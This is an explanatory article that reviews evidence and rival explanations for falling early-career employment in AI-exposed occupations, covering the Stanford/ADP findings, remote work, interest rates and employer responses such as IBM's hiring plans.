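In the appendix, the economists describe a different procedure. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI language model, ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles. The model rated from 1 to 10 how much each job relies on codified knowledge and then, in a separate query, how much it relies on tacit knowledge. The instructions gave mathematics, law and programming as examples of codified knowledge, and negotiation, coaching and mechanical repair as examples of tacit knowledge. The economists averaged the ratings within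 each occupation and sorted the occupations into four groups by splitting both scales at the mean. The main text doesn't mention that a language model did the scoring.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations high in codified knowledge than in those low in it. Among older workers, employment grew faster in occupations high in tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings in their August summary as new evidence about the mechanism, but in the study they call them "purely suggestive".

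The codified pattern is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for the share of workers in an occupation who have a degree. Jobs that rely on textbooks are mostly jobs for graduates, so the economists cannot tell whether AI is replacing codified knowledge or something else is going wrong for young graduates. The tacit pattern among experienced workers still holds after the same adjustment. The evidence that experience protects people is therefore stronger than the evidence that book learning exposes them.

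The classification of the examples is also debatable. The instructions class customer service as tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Yet customer service representatives are one of the study's main examples of an occupation in which young workers have fared poorly. The model may still have rated that job low on tacit knowledge, but another team could reasonably have classified the examples differently.

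### Evidence from other data

ADP's records don't show which firms use AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states, grouped by Claude use relative to the size of the labor force. In the states with the heaviest use, early-career employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19%. This figure is a simple decline, unrelated to the 19% kept-pace gap. Employment fell least in the states with the lightest use. That pattern would be expected if AI were responsible, but states with heavy AI use also differ from other states in their industries and costs.

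Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms directly, using LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They identified firms adopting generative AI by searching the advertisements for "GenAI integrator" jobs, which involve building the technology into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had advertised at least one such job.

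From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at these firms moved in parallel with junior employment elsewhere. It began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9% lower, relative to other firms, six quarters later. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing faster than elsewhere, as it had for years. The economists also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole company, and again found a gap of roughly 9%. When they aligned firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was down 8% after eight quarters.

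The decline came from lower hiring here too. Departures of juniors also fell, but by less than hiring did. These results closely match the Stanford findings, even though they come from different records and define seniority by job title instead of age.

Adopters account for about 16% of employment in the data, so if they employ juniors in the same proportion as other firms, a 9% shortfall among them comes to about 1.4% of all junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger warn against extrapolating from their estimate, which could be too low or too high. Many firms use AI without advertising for an integrator, which probably makes the measured effect too small. On the other hand, juniors whom adopters turn away may find work at other firms, and a comparison between firms doesn't measure the change in total junior employment.

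Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found a similar decline in government records that link employers with their employees. The records list industries but not occupations, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The main cause was a drop in hiring. The rate of hiring, relative to the number of young workers employed, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because that number had fallen.

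These data are valuable because they don't share the bias of ADP's client list. They are also cruder, because an insurance company's receptionist and its cook both count as exposed. Tucker found some signs that the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline to changes in interest rates.

Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out, and Hosseini and Lichtinger date the break to early 2023. This timing is a problem for the AI explanation, because few firms could have handed much junior work to AI by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do. An employer who believes AI will soon do a job, and knows that dismissing people is expensive, has a reason to stop hiring for it now. Hosseini and Lichtinger cannot test this with their data, and they point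 out that if firms overestimated AI, the decline may prove temporary.

The notes to the dashboard, however, attribute the declines before 2024 mostly to causes other than AI. They cite a February 2026 update by the Stanford economists, in which the declines became statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls. If the notes are right, the early drop that Tucker and the Harvard economists found is not good evidence of an AI effect, even though its timing suggests one.

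None of this work gives a reason to think that firms adopting AI would otherwise have hired like other firms. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to employ fewer juniors may adopt it sooner. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a November study of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, addresses this problem most directly. It uses an instrument, which is something that makes some firms more likely to adopt the tool but should not affect their hiring in any other way. The instrument is based on procurement.

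The researchers found that Copilot reduced technical hiring without increasing departures. Firms posted fewer technical jobs, but the advertisements stayed up for as long as before, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people, not that they struggled to find them. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into roles that consist largely of writing code. The researchers estimate that adoption cuts this share to 52%. For example, if a firm used to hire 72 juniors for such roles and 28 for other technical work, and it still hires the 28, a 52% share means that it now hires only about 30 for coding.

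This is the best evidence so far that an AI tool *causes* firms to hire fewer beginners. But it covers programmers, whose work is unusually easy for AI to do and to check, so it is weak evidence about receptionists or human resources staff.

The widest study appeared on 21 September. Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London examined 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, according to *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. Over five years, senior employment at companies adopting AI rose by 6.7% and junior employment fell by 3%. Total employment at these companies grew faster than elsewhere, while the share of juniors fell by 1.9 percentage points. The economists conclude that, in exposed occupations, AI lets firms manage with fewer juniors but leads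 them to employ more senior staff.

This appears to be the working paper that the Stanford economists cited in August as *AI and Labor Around the World*. It finds the same pattern in countries as different as Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Britain, with somewhat larger losses for junior workers in richer and more digitized economies. But Chandar also co-wrote the Stanford study, so the paper tests the pattern on new data without being an independent check. The data begin in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and Bloomberg's story doesn't make clear how much of the 3% came after its release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the paper for its warnings about this kind of comparison, including that firms choose whether to adopt AI.

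### Where the next experienced workers come from

One worry is that if firms hire fewer beginners now, they will have fewer experienced people to choose from in ten years. This is because tacit knowledge protects senior staff from AI, and people get it by doing junior work for several years.

Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), three economists in Barcelona, have built a model in which workers choose between earning more while young and gaining experience that pays off later. Automating junior tasks can disrupt how people build skill, and the economists study how this affects a country's long-run output.

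A firm may not be able to avoid the problem by training its own people, because trained people can leave. Suppose that training a junior takes two years, and that for the next five years the trained accountant brings in $30,000 a year more than they are paid, or $150,000 in all. Suppose also that only one trainee in three stays, and the others go to rivals as soon as they finish training. The firm can then expect to get back $50,000 per trainee. These figures and the ones in the table are invented for illustration.

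| Per trainee | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and supervision over two years | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Value of the trainee's work | $145,000 | $100,000 |
| Net cost of training | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected return to the firm | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Gain or loss for the firm** | **+$35,000** | **−$10,000** |
| Gain for all firms together | +$135,000 | +$90,000 |

Before AI, a trainee's routine work almost paid for the training, so a firm could afford to lose two of every three trainees. Once AI does that work cheaply, a trainee costs the firm more than it can expect to get back. Training is still well worth it for the profession, because the accountant will be productive at whichever firm they end up. But each firm does better by hiring accountants that other firms have trained, and if they all do this, there will soon be none to hire.

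In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker pointed out that trainees can get around this by accepting lower wages while they learn, in effect paying for their own training. In the example, the firm would break even if the junior took $5,000 a year less. So far, there is little sign of this happening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relation between AI exposure and young recruits' inflation-adjusted starting pay. New graduates with rent and student loans may not be able to work for much less, and many employers are reluctant to cut starting salaries.

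The obvious objection is that AI may learn to do mid-level work as well. In that case there will be no shortage of experienced accountants in 2036, because firms won't need as many, and an employer who trains juniors today is wasting money. This objection is serious because the mechanism depends on something AI cannot do yet, and AI has been improving fast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Tacit knowledge may not stay out of reach, particularly once firms start recording how their experienced people work.

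The dashboard already shows muted signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34. According to Richardson, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 in highly exposed jobs fell by 2.1% in the year to July 2026, while it rose by 1.8% in the least exposed jobs, a gap of 3.9 points. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the gap was only 3 points, because employment in the least exposed jobs was flat.

The numbers could mean that AI has begun to affect more experienced workers, but they could also reflect the smaller intakes of 2023 and 2024 getting older. A person who was 26 in July 2026 was 22 when ChatGPT came out, and looked for a first job during the slump in hiring. Those smaller intakes would reduce employment in the next age group even if AI had not improved. On this second reading, the numbers show an early stage of the shortage that the objection dismisses.

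Data on hiring and pay could distinguish between the two explanations, but headcounts can't. If AI is taking over mid-level work, firms should be less keen to recruit 28-year-olds with several years' experience. If such people are becoming scarce, firms should compete for them and offer higher pay.

Even if the objection is right, it is no comfort to young people, because the jobs above entry level will go too. Employers also risk more by stopping training than by continuing it. If a firm trains juniors and AI proves able to do their later jobs, the firm loses the cost of the training, $60,000 per junior in the example, whereas a profession that stops training will need years to produce the people it lacks if AI can't do those jobs.

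## The case that AI is not the main cause

Doubters make two claims about the Stanford finding, often together, though either could be true without the other. One is that something other than AI explains why young workers in jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind. The other is that the gap is too small or too uncertain to amount to a crisis.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, which sells AI, call young workers' difficulties "palpable and distressing" but blame them on the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022 rather than on AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, also regard the fall in junior hiring as serious, but they blame remote work. *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, states most bluntly that there is a crisis and that AI did not cause it. The institute's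 researchers point to weak summer hiring of teenagers, in industries that AI has barely touched.

*The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, makes only the claim about size. It describes a graduate unemployment rate of a little over 5% as a change but not an apocalypse. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, makes both claims. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Slok attributes the trouble to a job market with little hiring or firing, and that he asks "where is the AI jobs crisis?"

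### Testing the rival causes

The Stanford economists tested several rival causes in the same way. They calculated how much early-career employment changed in each of 608 occupations between November 2022 and June 2026. The fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had a shortfall of 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The economists then repeated the comparison among occupations that are alike in some other respect, such as sensitivity to interest rates. If interest rates were the real cause, most of the shortfall should disappear.

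The table gives the results in percentage points, for firms with records since 2018 and for the larger set with records since 2021. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Adjusted for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9* | −19.3* |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8* | −17.4* |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2* | −18.5* |
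| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3* | −17.1* |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

An adjustment like this is only as good as the measure behind it, so each line needs a closer look.

### Interest rates and timing

When interest rates rise, borrowing costs more and firms put off expanding. Eight months before ChatGPT came out, the Federal Reserve began its steepest rate increases in four decades. Iscenko and Curto Millet examined 238 million American job advertisements, using the same exposure scores as the Stanford economists. Advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. They argue that payrolls shrank later because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave.

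They also think firms would have had to react impossibly fast for AI to be the main cause. Almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with privacy and security assurances for companies, until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

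The Stanford economists replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates than average. Construction, for instance, is highly sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity therefore moves the main estimate only from −17.9 to −17.8.

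The Google economists cite the same research by Zens's team for the opposite point, that rate rises do the most harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But that research dates from 2020, when "easy to automate" did not mean easy for a language model, so the Stanford comparison is more direct. The Stanford authors acknowledge that Zens's team studied rate changes before 2020, which worked mainly through goods-producing industries, and that the 2022 increases may have hit software and finance firms in ways the measure misses. Adjusting for the measure would not remove those effects.

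Two other results help address that weakness. Dropping computer occupations from the comparison leaves the estimate almost unchanged, and dropping technology firms reduces it only slightly. Interest rates stopped rising and then fell while the gap kept widening, so high rates are a poor explanation for what happened in 2025 and 2026, though they are a good one for the hiring slump of 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that the decline within firms is significant only from 2024, a point the dashboard's method notes cite. That date also helps answer the objection about timing, since firms had AI tools they could use by then. But this answer is weaker now than it was in February, because it relies on the within-firm regression, which has since become more sensitive to how the economists specify it. The regression also now shows a larger decline in the second most exposed fifth than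 in the most exposed. If AI were driving the decline, the most exposed fifth should show the larger decline.

Some data on job advertisements also suggest that AI is not the main cause. If AI were replacing beginners, advertisements for junior posts should have fallen further than those for senior posts. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in occupations exposed to AI the two fell roughly in parallel, and junior advertisements steadied sooner. The literature review in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes a second study of job advertisements that found no significantly steeper fall for juniors. Lambert and Schindler, however, studied 407 million advertisements from four countries and found that the share open to people with little experience did shrink in exposed occupations, though they don't think AI was the reason.

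### Remote work

Beginners learn a job largely by asking colleagues who sit nearby. When those colleagues work from home, beginners learn more slowly and take more effort to supervise, so firms have more reason to hire experienced workers. Lambert and Schindler cite field research on software engineers in which sitting near colleagues increased the feedback engineers received by 18.3%, and young engineers benefited most.

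Remote work is hard to separate from AI because both affect the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical order. Anyone who looks only at AI exposure may therefore mistake the effects of remote work for effects of AI.

Lambert and Schindler combined the advertisements with records of 243 million hires in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The junior share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points more in occupations two standard deviations higher in either AI exposure or remote-work exposure, when each was considered separately. When the economists included both measures in one regression, the association with remote work remained, while the association with AI exposure shrank sharply and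 was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations.

In the Stanford data, adjusting for the same remote-work measure reduces the 17.9 points to 15.2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran Lambert and Schindler's regression on ADP's records and got the opposite result. The figures below are changes in the junior share of new hires between 2019 and 2025, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

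| | AI exposure | Remote-work exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated separately | −1.06* | −0.32 |
| Estimated together | −1.52* | +0.59 |

The Stanford economists count a hire as junior by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler go by the post and the person's work history. A 35-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job is junior only by the second definition. The Stanford economists attribute the disagreement to the samples because the regressions are the same, but this is not quite right given the different definitions, which they note elsewhere in the paper.

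The replication's result also depends on its starting year. In the joint regression, the AI estimate relative to 2019 is −0.59 for 2018, almost as large as the −0.64 for 2022. So 2019 seems to have been an unusually good year for juniors in exposed jobs. The fall by 2025 is about 0.9 points measured from 2018, compared with 1.5 measured from 2019.

Results from a third source of data fall between those from the other two. Dominski and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, since updated) uses the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. At least half of their estimated AI effect remains after they adjust for remote work, whichever measure of it they use.

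The evidence hardest to reconcile with the remote-work explanation comes from AI-exposed jobs that people can't do at home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in these jobs than in less exposed jobs that also require attendance, and supervisors working from home can't explain that difference.

Lambert and Schindler claim less than some of their readers do. They say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI, that their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and that they do not dispute studies that avoid exposure scores. A press statement from the University of Warwick, where Lambert works, leaves these qualifications out of its headline: *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*. The statement presents the finding as good news because firms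 can reorganize training and mentoring, which is "a much more manageable problem" than displacement by AI.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also sees remote work as a driving force, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* (2026). Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019. That rise is a different quantity from the Stanford gap and covers a longer period, so the estimate does not mean that remote work explains 64% of the gap.

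Remote work and AI may be connected causes rather than competing explanations. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that working from home broke junior jobs into separate pieces of work that a machine can read. A task that a manager has learned to send to a stranger by message is easy to send to a language model. If Deming is right, adjusting for remote work also removes some of the effect of AI, and no regression on exposure scores will cleanly separate the two effects.

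### Education, a rival cause or a route

Only the adjustment for education makes a large difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimate from 18 points to 9 in the sample that starts in 2018, and from 19 points to 6 in the sample that starts in 2021.

The interpretation depends on why education matters. If students learned less during the pandemic, and employers have hired fewer recent graduates because those graduates are less prepared, then education would be a rival cause. Graduates would struggle to find work whether or not AI could do their jobs, and the smaller estimate would be closer to the truth.

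If AI is good at exactly what degree courses teach, then education is the route by which AI acts, and the larger estimate is the better one. If firms hire fewer junior accountants because of AI, comparing those accountants only with other graduates, many of whom AI affects too, hides part of the damage. It would be like testing whether smoking shortens lives by comparing smokers with non-smokers whose lungs are equally damaged.

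There are too few graduate jobs that AI can't do to test directly whether AI is the main cause. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues split occupations by education instead. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure to AI made little difference, which suggests a problem with graduate work in general. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. AI looks like a more likely cause there, because poor university teaching can't explain the difference.

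The statistical uncertainty is wider than the economists' range of 9 to 18 points. When the regression includes interest rates, remote work and education, the estimated shortfall for firms since 2018 is 8.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3.

### What was already happening before ChatGPT

Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was moving apart, and then back together, well before November 2022. During the pandemic, office staff mostly kept their jobs while restaurants and shops laid people off. By the middle of 2020, early-career employment in the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, relative to 2018 and 2019. It has since lost about 30 points. The first 13 reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took the most exposed occupations below their starting position relative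 to the least exposed.

Economists call such earlier movement a pre-trend, and it makes the cause of any later decline harder to identify. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that a return to normal would have ended once employment reached its old level. Employment in the exposed occupations was back at that level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because it does not easily explain the pace of the fall. The 13-point loss between mid-2020 and November 2022 averages roughly 0.45 points a month, and the 17-point loss between then and June 2026 averages about 0.4. On these averages, the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT came out. Reopening restaurants may have caused the early part and AI the later part, but AI's effect would have had to take over at about the moment the restaurant effect ran out, and at much the same pace.

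According to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, recent graduates' employment lead over all workers has trended downward since the 2010s. The lead reached a post-pandemic peak of 12.1 percentage points in the summer of 2021, then shrank by 0.6 points before ChatGPT's release and by a further point in the year after. This was a faster decline, but it came in 2023, when few firms made much use of AI.

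### How far the gap extends beyond ADP

The gap is much smaller in national data. It was −0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, in the American Community Survey between 2022 and 2024, compared with −0.132 in the ADP sample. The margin of error for the survey estimate runs from a shortfall of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1.

Part of the difference may come from the survey's weighting. The Census Bureau recently changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the weight it gives each respondent, and it advises against comparing totals between years. Without the weights, the gap in the survey rises to 4.7 points, which is still little more than a third of ADP's figure.

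Brynjolfsson and colleagues then compared the two sources by industry, restricting the survey to full-time employees like those in ADP's records.

| Gap between most and least exposed, 2022 to 2024, in percentage points | ADP sample | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
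| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

ADP's data and the national data agree almost exactly on professional services, information and finance, so the decline there is not peculiar to ADP's clients. They disagree completely on schools, hospitals and government, where young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13% nationally. ADP's sample underrepresents that sector, which employs 16% of its early-career workers compared with 24% nationally, and overrepresents professional services, information and finance, which employ 34% compared with 22% nationally.

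A young accountant rejected by a bank may therefore be doing a hospital's accounts. If many have made that kind of move, the ADP figures overstate how many exposed jobs young people have lost nationwide, which would be the best support for the claim that the gap is too small for a crisis. But the survey comparison stops in 2024, and by mid-2026 the gap in ADP's records had grown to 20.5 points. The government records Tucker uses in *You're (not) Hired*, which do not depend on ADP's client list, also show a clear decline among young workers in exposed industries.

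### Unemployment in 2026

Some of the strongest evidence against a crisis appeared after the August revision. Fairlie and Wu found no jump in graduate unemployment, in a paper that TechSpot covered in late September in *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. This group's unemployment rate was 6.3% in the summer of 2022, 7.8% in the summer of 2024 and 7.3% in the summer of 2026. The economists chose summers because new graduates look for work then, and the rate is nearly two points higher than in the rest of the year.

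Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where more people can work remotely. That fits Lambert and Schindler's argument better than the AI explanation.

The decline in exposed occupations removed about 6 of every 100 early-career jobs in the Stanford study's ADP sample. If each lost job had left a young person unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by roughly six percentage points. Among recent graduates, it has risen by one point since 2022. Most of the people who would once have held these jobs must be doing something else, unless the jobs have moved to employers outside the sample.

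Some graduates may have taken jobs that don't need a degree, though the Economic Policy Institute notes in *Class of 2026* (2026) that the share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly in three years. Others may have stayed on for a master's degree. Fairlie and Wu's figures exclude students, so they don't count this group.

The paper also cannot rule out a slow deterioration since 2023. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with four earlier summers, of which only 2022 came before ChatGPT. They would have noticed a sudden jump this year, but a gradual rise would have raised the figures for the other three summers too, and 2026 would then look normal.

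A different Stanford group produced the summer's other much-cited document, *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July policy brief by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). McEntarfer ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025. The three report that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. They conclude that the whole labor market has softened and that AI's effect on total employment is probably small.

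Those figures are a poor measure of the market for first jobs. They cover workers of all ages, and people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the total. More importantly, the government assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job appears in neither figure. Mahoney and colleagues don't use the figures to dismiss the Stanford study. They put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and say that AI may be partly responsible. In their view, other causes probably explain the slump around 2022, and AI becomes a more plausible cause from 2024.

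Research from other countries is just as divided. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites Swedish research that found employment declines among young people in occupations exposed to AI, and research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found no distinct effect after language models arrived.

### Low hire, low fire

Fortune (2025) described Slok's explanation at the beginning of August 2025, more than three weeks before the Stanford study appeared. In his account, employers were unsure about tariffs, inflation and regulation, so they held off on both dismissals and hiring. That does little harm to people with jobs, but people looking for their first one depend entirely on hiring.

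A hypothetical firm has 1,000 employees, 150 of whom leave in a normal year. The firm replaces them all, and 50 of the replacements are beginners. Then the job market becomes uncertain, employees are less willing to quit, and only 90 leave. If the firm replaces them with the same mix as before, it hires 30 beginners instead of 50. Openings for beginners have fallen by 40%, even though the firm still employs 1,000 people and may never have bought any AI.

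ADP's records fit this account well. Since 2022, rates of hiring and departure have both fallen, at every age and every level of exposure.

A general hiring freeze explains why young workers suffer, but the Stanford study found a gap between young workers in different occupations, such as accountants and cooks. Iscenko and Curto Millet offer part of an explanation, based on how a workforce ages. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hired and dismissed nobody for a year, it would have no 22-year-olds left, and the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter. The group aged 26 to 30 would stay the same size, because as many people would age into it as out of it. The payroll would show a decline only among the youngest workers, even though the firm had treated all ages alike.

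The effect is stronger in occupations exposed to AI, where people tend to start later. During a hiring freeze, many cooks who already have jobs at 21 will turn 22, but very few accountants will because hardly any start work that young.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on groups where the difference in starting age should matter less. They found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, and another among workers aged 18 to 21, though that group is small and its numbers fluctuate. They conclude that firms have cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than the difference in starting age can explain.

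A single lasting drop in hiring can also explain only four years of decline. If hiring of 22-year-olds falls by a tenth and stays there, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 2.5% a year for four years and then stops shrinking, because by then everyone in it joined after the drop. If the drop came in the spring of 2022, the decline should have ended by the spring of 2026. Early-career employment in exposed jobs was still falling in July 2026, though more slowly than in June. Either the hiring freeze deepened well after 2022, or another cause has added to the decline.

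AI could also be reducing hiring indirectly, if employers are waiting to see what it can do before they hire. Payroll data cannot distinguish these employers from those who are waiting because of tariffs.

### Where the explanations predict different things

More adjustments to the same payroll records are unlikely to settle the matter, because exposure to AI overlaps with education and remote work in almost every occupation. Events that change only one of these causes would be more useful.

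| What to watch | If AI is the main cause | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring recovers across the economy | Beginners in exposed jobs stay behind | They recover with everyone else (low hire, low fire; interest rates) |
| Firms call staff back to the office and go on using AI | Junior hiring stays low | Junior hiring picks up (remote work) |
| Students whose courses the pandemic did not disrupt start looking for work | The gap persists | The gap narrows (education) |
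| Firms with similar finances and office rules differ only in their use of AI | Those that use it hire fewer beginners | Both kinds hire alike |
| National surveys cover 2025 and 2026 | The gap widens outside ADP's client list too | It stays close to zero (an unrepresentative sample) |

The return to the office may offer the cleanest test, because firms differ in when and how strictly they require it. But researchers would also need to know each firm's use of AI, which ADP's records don't include.

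An economy-wide recovery in hiring would be easier to observe. The Daily Upside reported that job openings jumped by 731,000 in April 2026 to their highest level in almost two years, but openings don't always lead to hires, and one month's rise doesn't establish a recovery. If hiring does recover and young accountants still can't find work while young cooks can, Slok's explanation will be hard to defend.

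## How employers responded

Employers have said very little about the Stanford study, although they should know why they left posts unfilled. ADP's records show that firms have hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but the records can't show why.

### Who commented on the study

No employer appears to have commented publicly on the August 2026 revision. ADP, which supplied the data, is the company closest to the research. Its chief economist, Richardson, appeared alongside Brynjolfsson in Lichtenberg's June profile for Fortune, but spoke for ADP as the data supplier rather than as a recruiter of graduates.

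The closest thing to an employer's response came before the revision, in Brynjolfsson's podcast interview with McKinsey. The firm's leaders asked about young workers and did not dispute the figures. Brooke Weddle, one of the leaders, said many organizations are "a little stuck" on how their hierarchy should change and risk going straight for efficiency. She was describing McKinsey's clients, not its own hiring.

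In almost everything else, employers describe their own hiring without mentioning the study, or answer surveys about their plans. Press reports can make such material look like a response to the study. *Will AI Be the Death of Entry-Level Jobs?* (Shein, 2025) presented a projected 1.6% rise in graduate hiring a few lines above the Stanford findings, as part of the same bad news. The employers behind that projection were not responding to the study, and they expected to hire slightly more graduates.

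### Leaving junior posts empty

Brynjolfsson told McKinsey in an interview that the pyramid in many companies, where people join at the bottom and work their way up, is becoming "more of a diamond shape". A diamond-shaped firm has few beginners and a wide middle. Business Today repeated this warning but credited it to "the report" rather than the interview. It also wrote that firms "may gradually" take this shape, whereas Brynjolfsson said it was already happening.

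He added that the flat base "isn't there anymore", which overstates his own data. Early-career employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 11%, so nearly nine-tenths of the base remains. Some firms may have stopped hiring beginners, but he did not say how many.

According to SIEPR's July policy brief, human resources executives say AI leads more often to merged roles and avoided hiring than to layoffs. For example, if a junior analyst who prepares figures resigns, the colleague who interprets them might take over the preparation with an AI tool, leaving the firm with no layoff to announce. This account fits the Stanford finding on hiring, though it is based on executives' statements rather than a count of missing jobs.

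Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that some companies using call centers with AI assistants concluded they could hire fewer of the most skilled workers, rather than fewer entry-level workers. In an earlier study of a call center, he and other researchers found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less skilled staff. The best agents did not improve, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. Brynjolfsson called the companies' conclusion short-sighted, because the assistant's good answers came from the most skilled workers.

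### Keeping juniors and changing the job

IBM has taken the most visible position on the other side. In February 2026 its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced that the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for "all these jobs that we are being told AI can do".

In Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), IBM's LaMoreaux says AI can do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, so the company has to rewrite every job. A junior developer who once spent 34 hours a week coding might now visit clients, help with marketing or build new products. IBM therefore accepts much of the Stanford economists' mechanism but still plans to hire more entry-level staff, partly to secure its future supply of experienced workers. LaMoreaux estimates that a firm without juniors would have to poach mid-level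 people from competitors at a 30% premium and then teach them how the company works. Fortune (2026) quotes her prediction that the most successful companies in three to five years will be those that "doubled down on entry-level hiring".

The plan is hard to check. IBM declined to disclose hiring figures, Constantz reports in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era*. Tripling could mean going from 300 hires to 900 or from 3,000 to 9,000, and in a company of about 270,000 people the smaller increase would be hard to notice. IBM's definition of "entry-level" also includes people returning to work or changing careers. A 45-year-old former teacher who joins as a junior developer would count toward IBM's target but not toward employment at ages 22 to 25. In 2025 the company also cut its workforce by about 1%, or some 2,700 people, which Axios reports was due to "business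 demand".

IBM also has products to sell, and its own article about the plan, *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*, ends by promoting its AI agents for human resources departments. Knight (2026) reports in *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy* that in September IBM's finance chief, Jim Kavanaugh, described $4.5 billion of productivity gains over three years as money the company could reinvest in growth and people. No figures on the tripling itself appear to have been published, so it is unclear whether IBM has carried out the plan.

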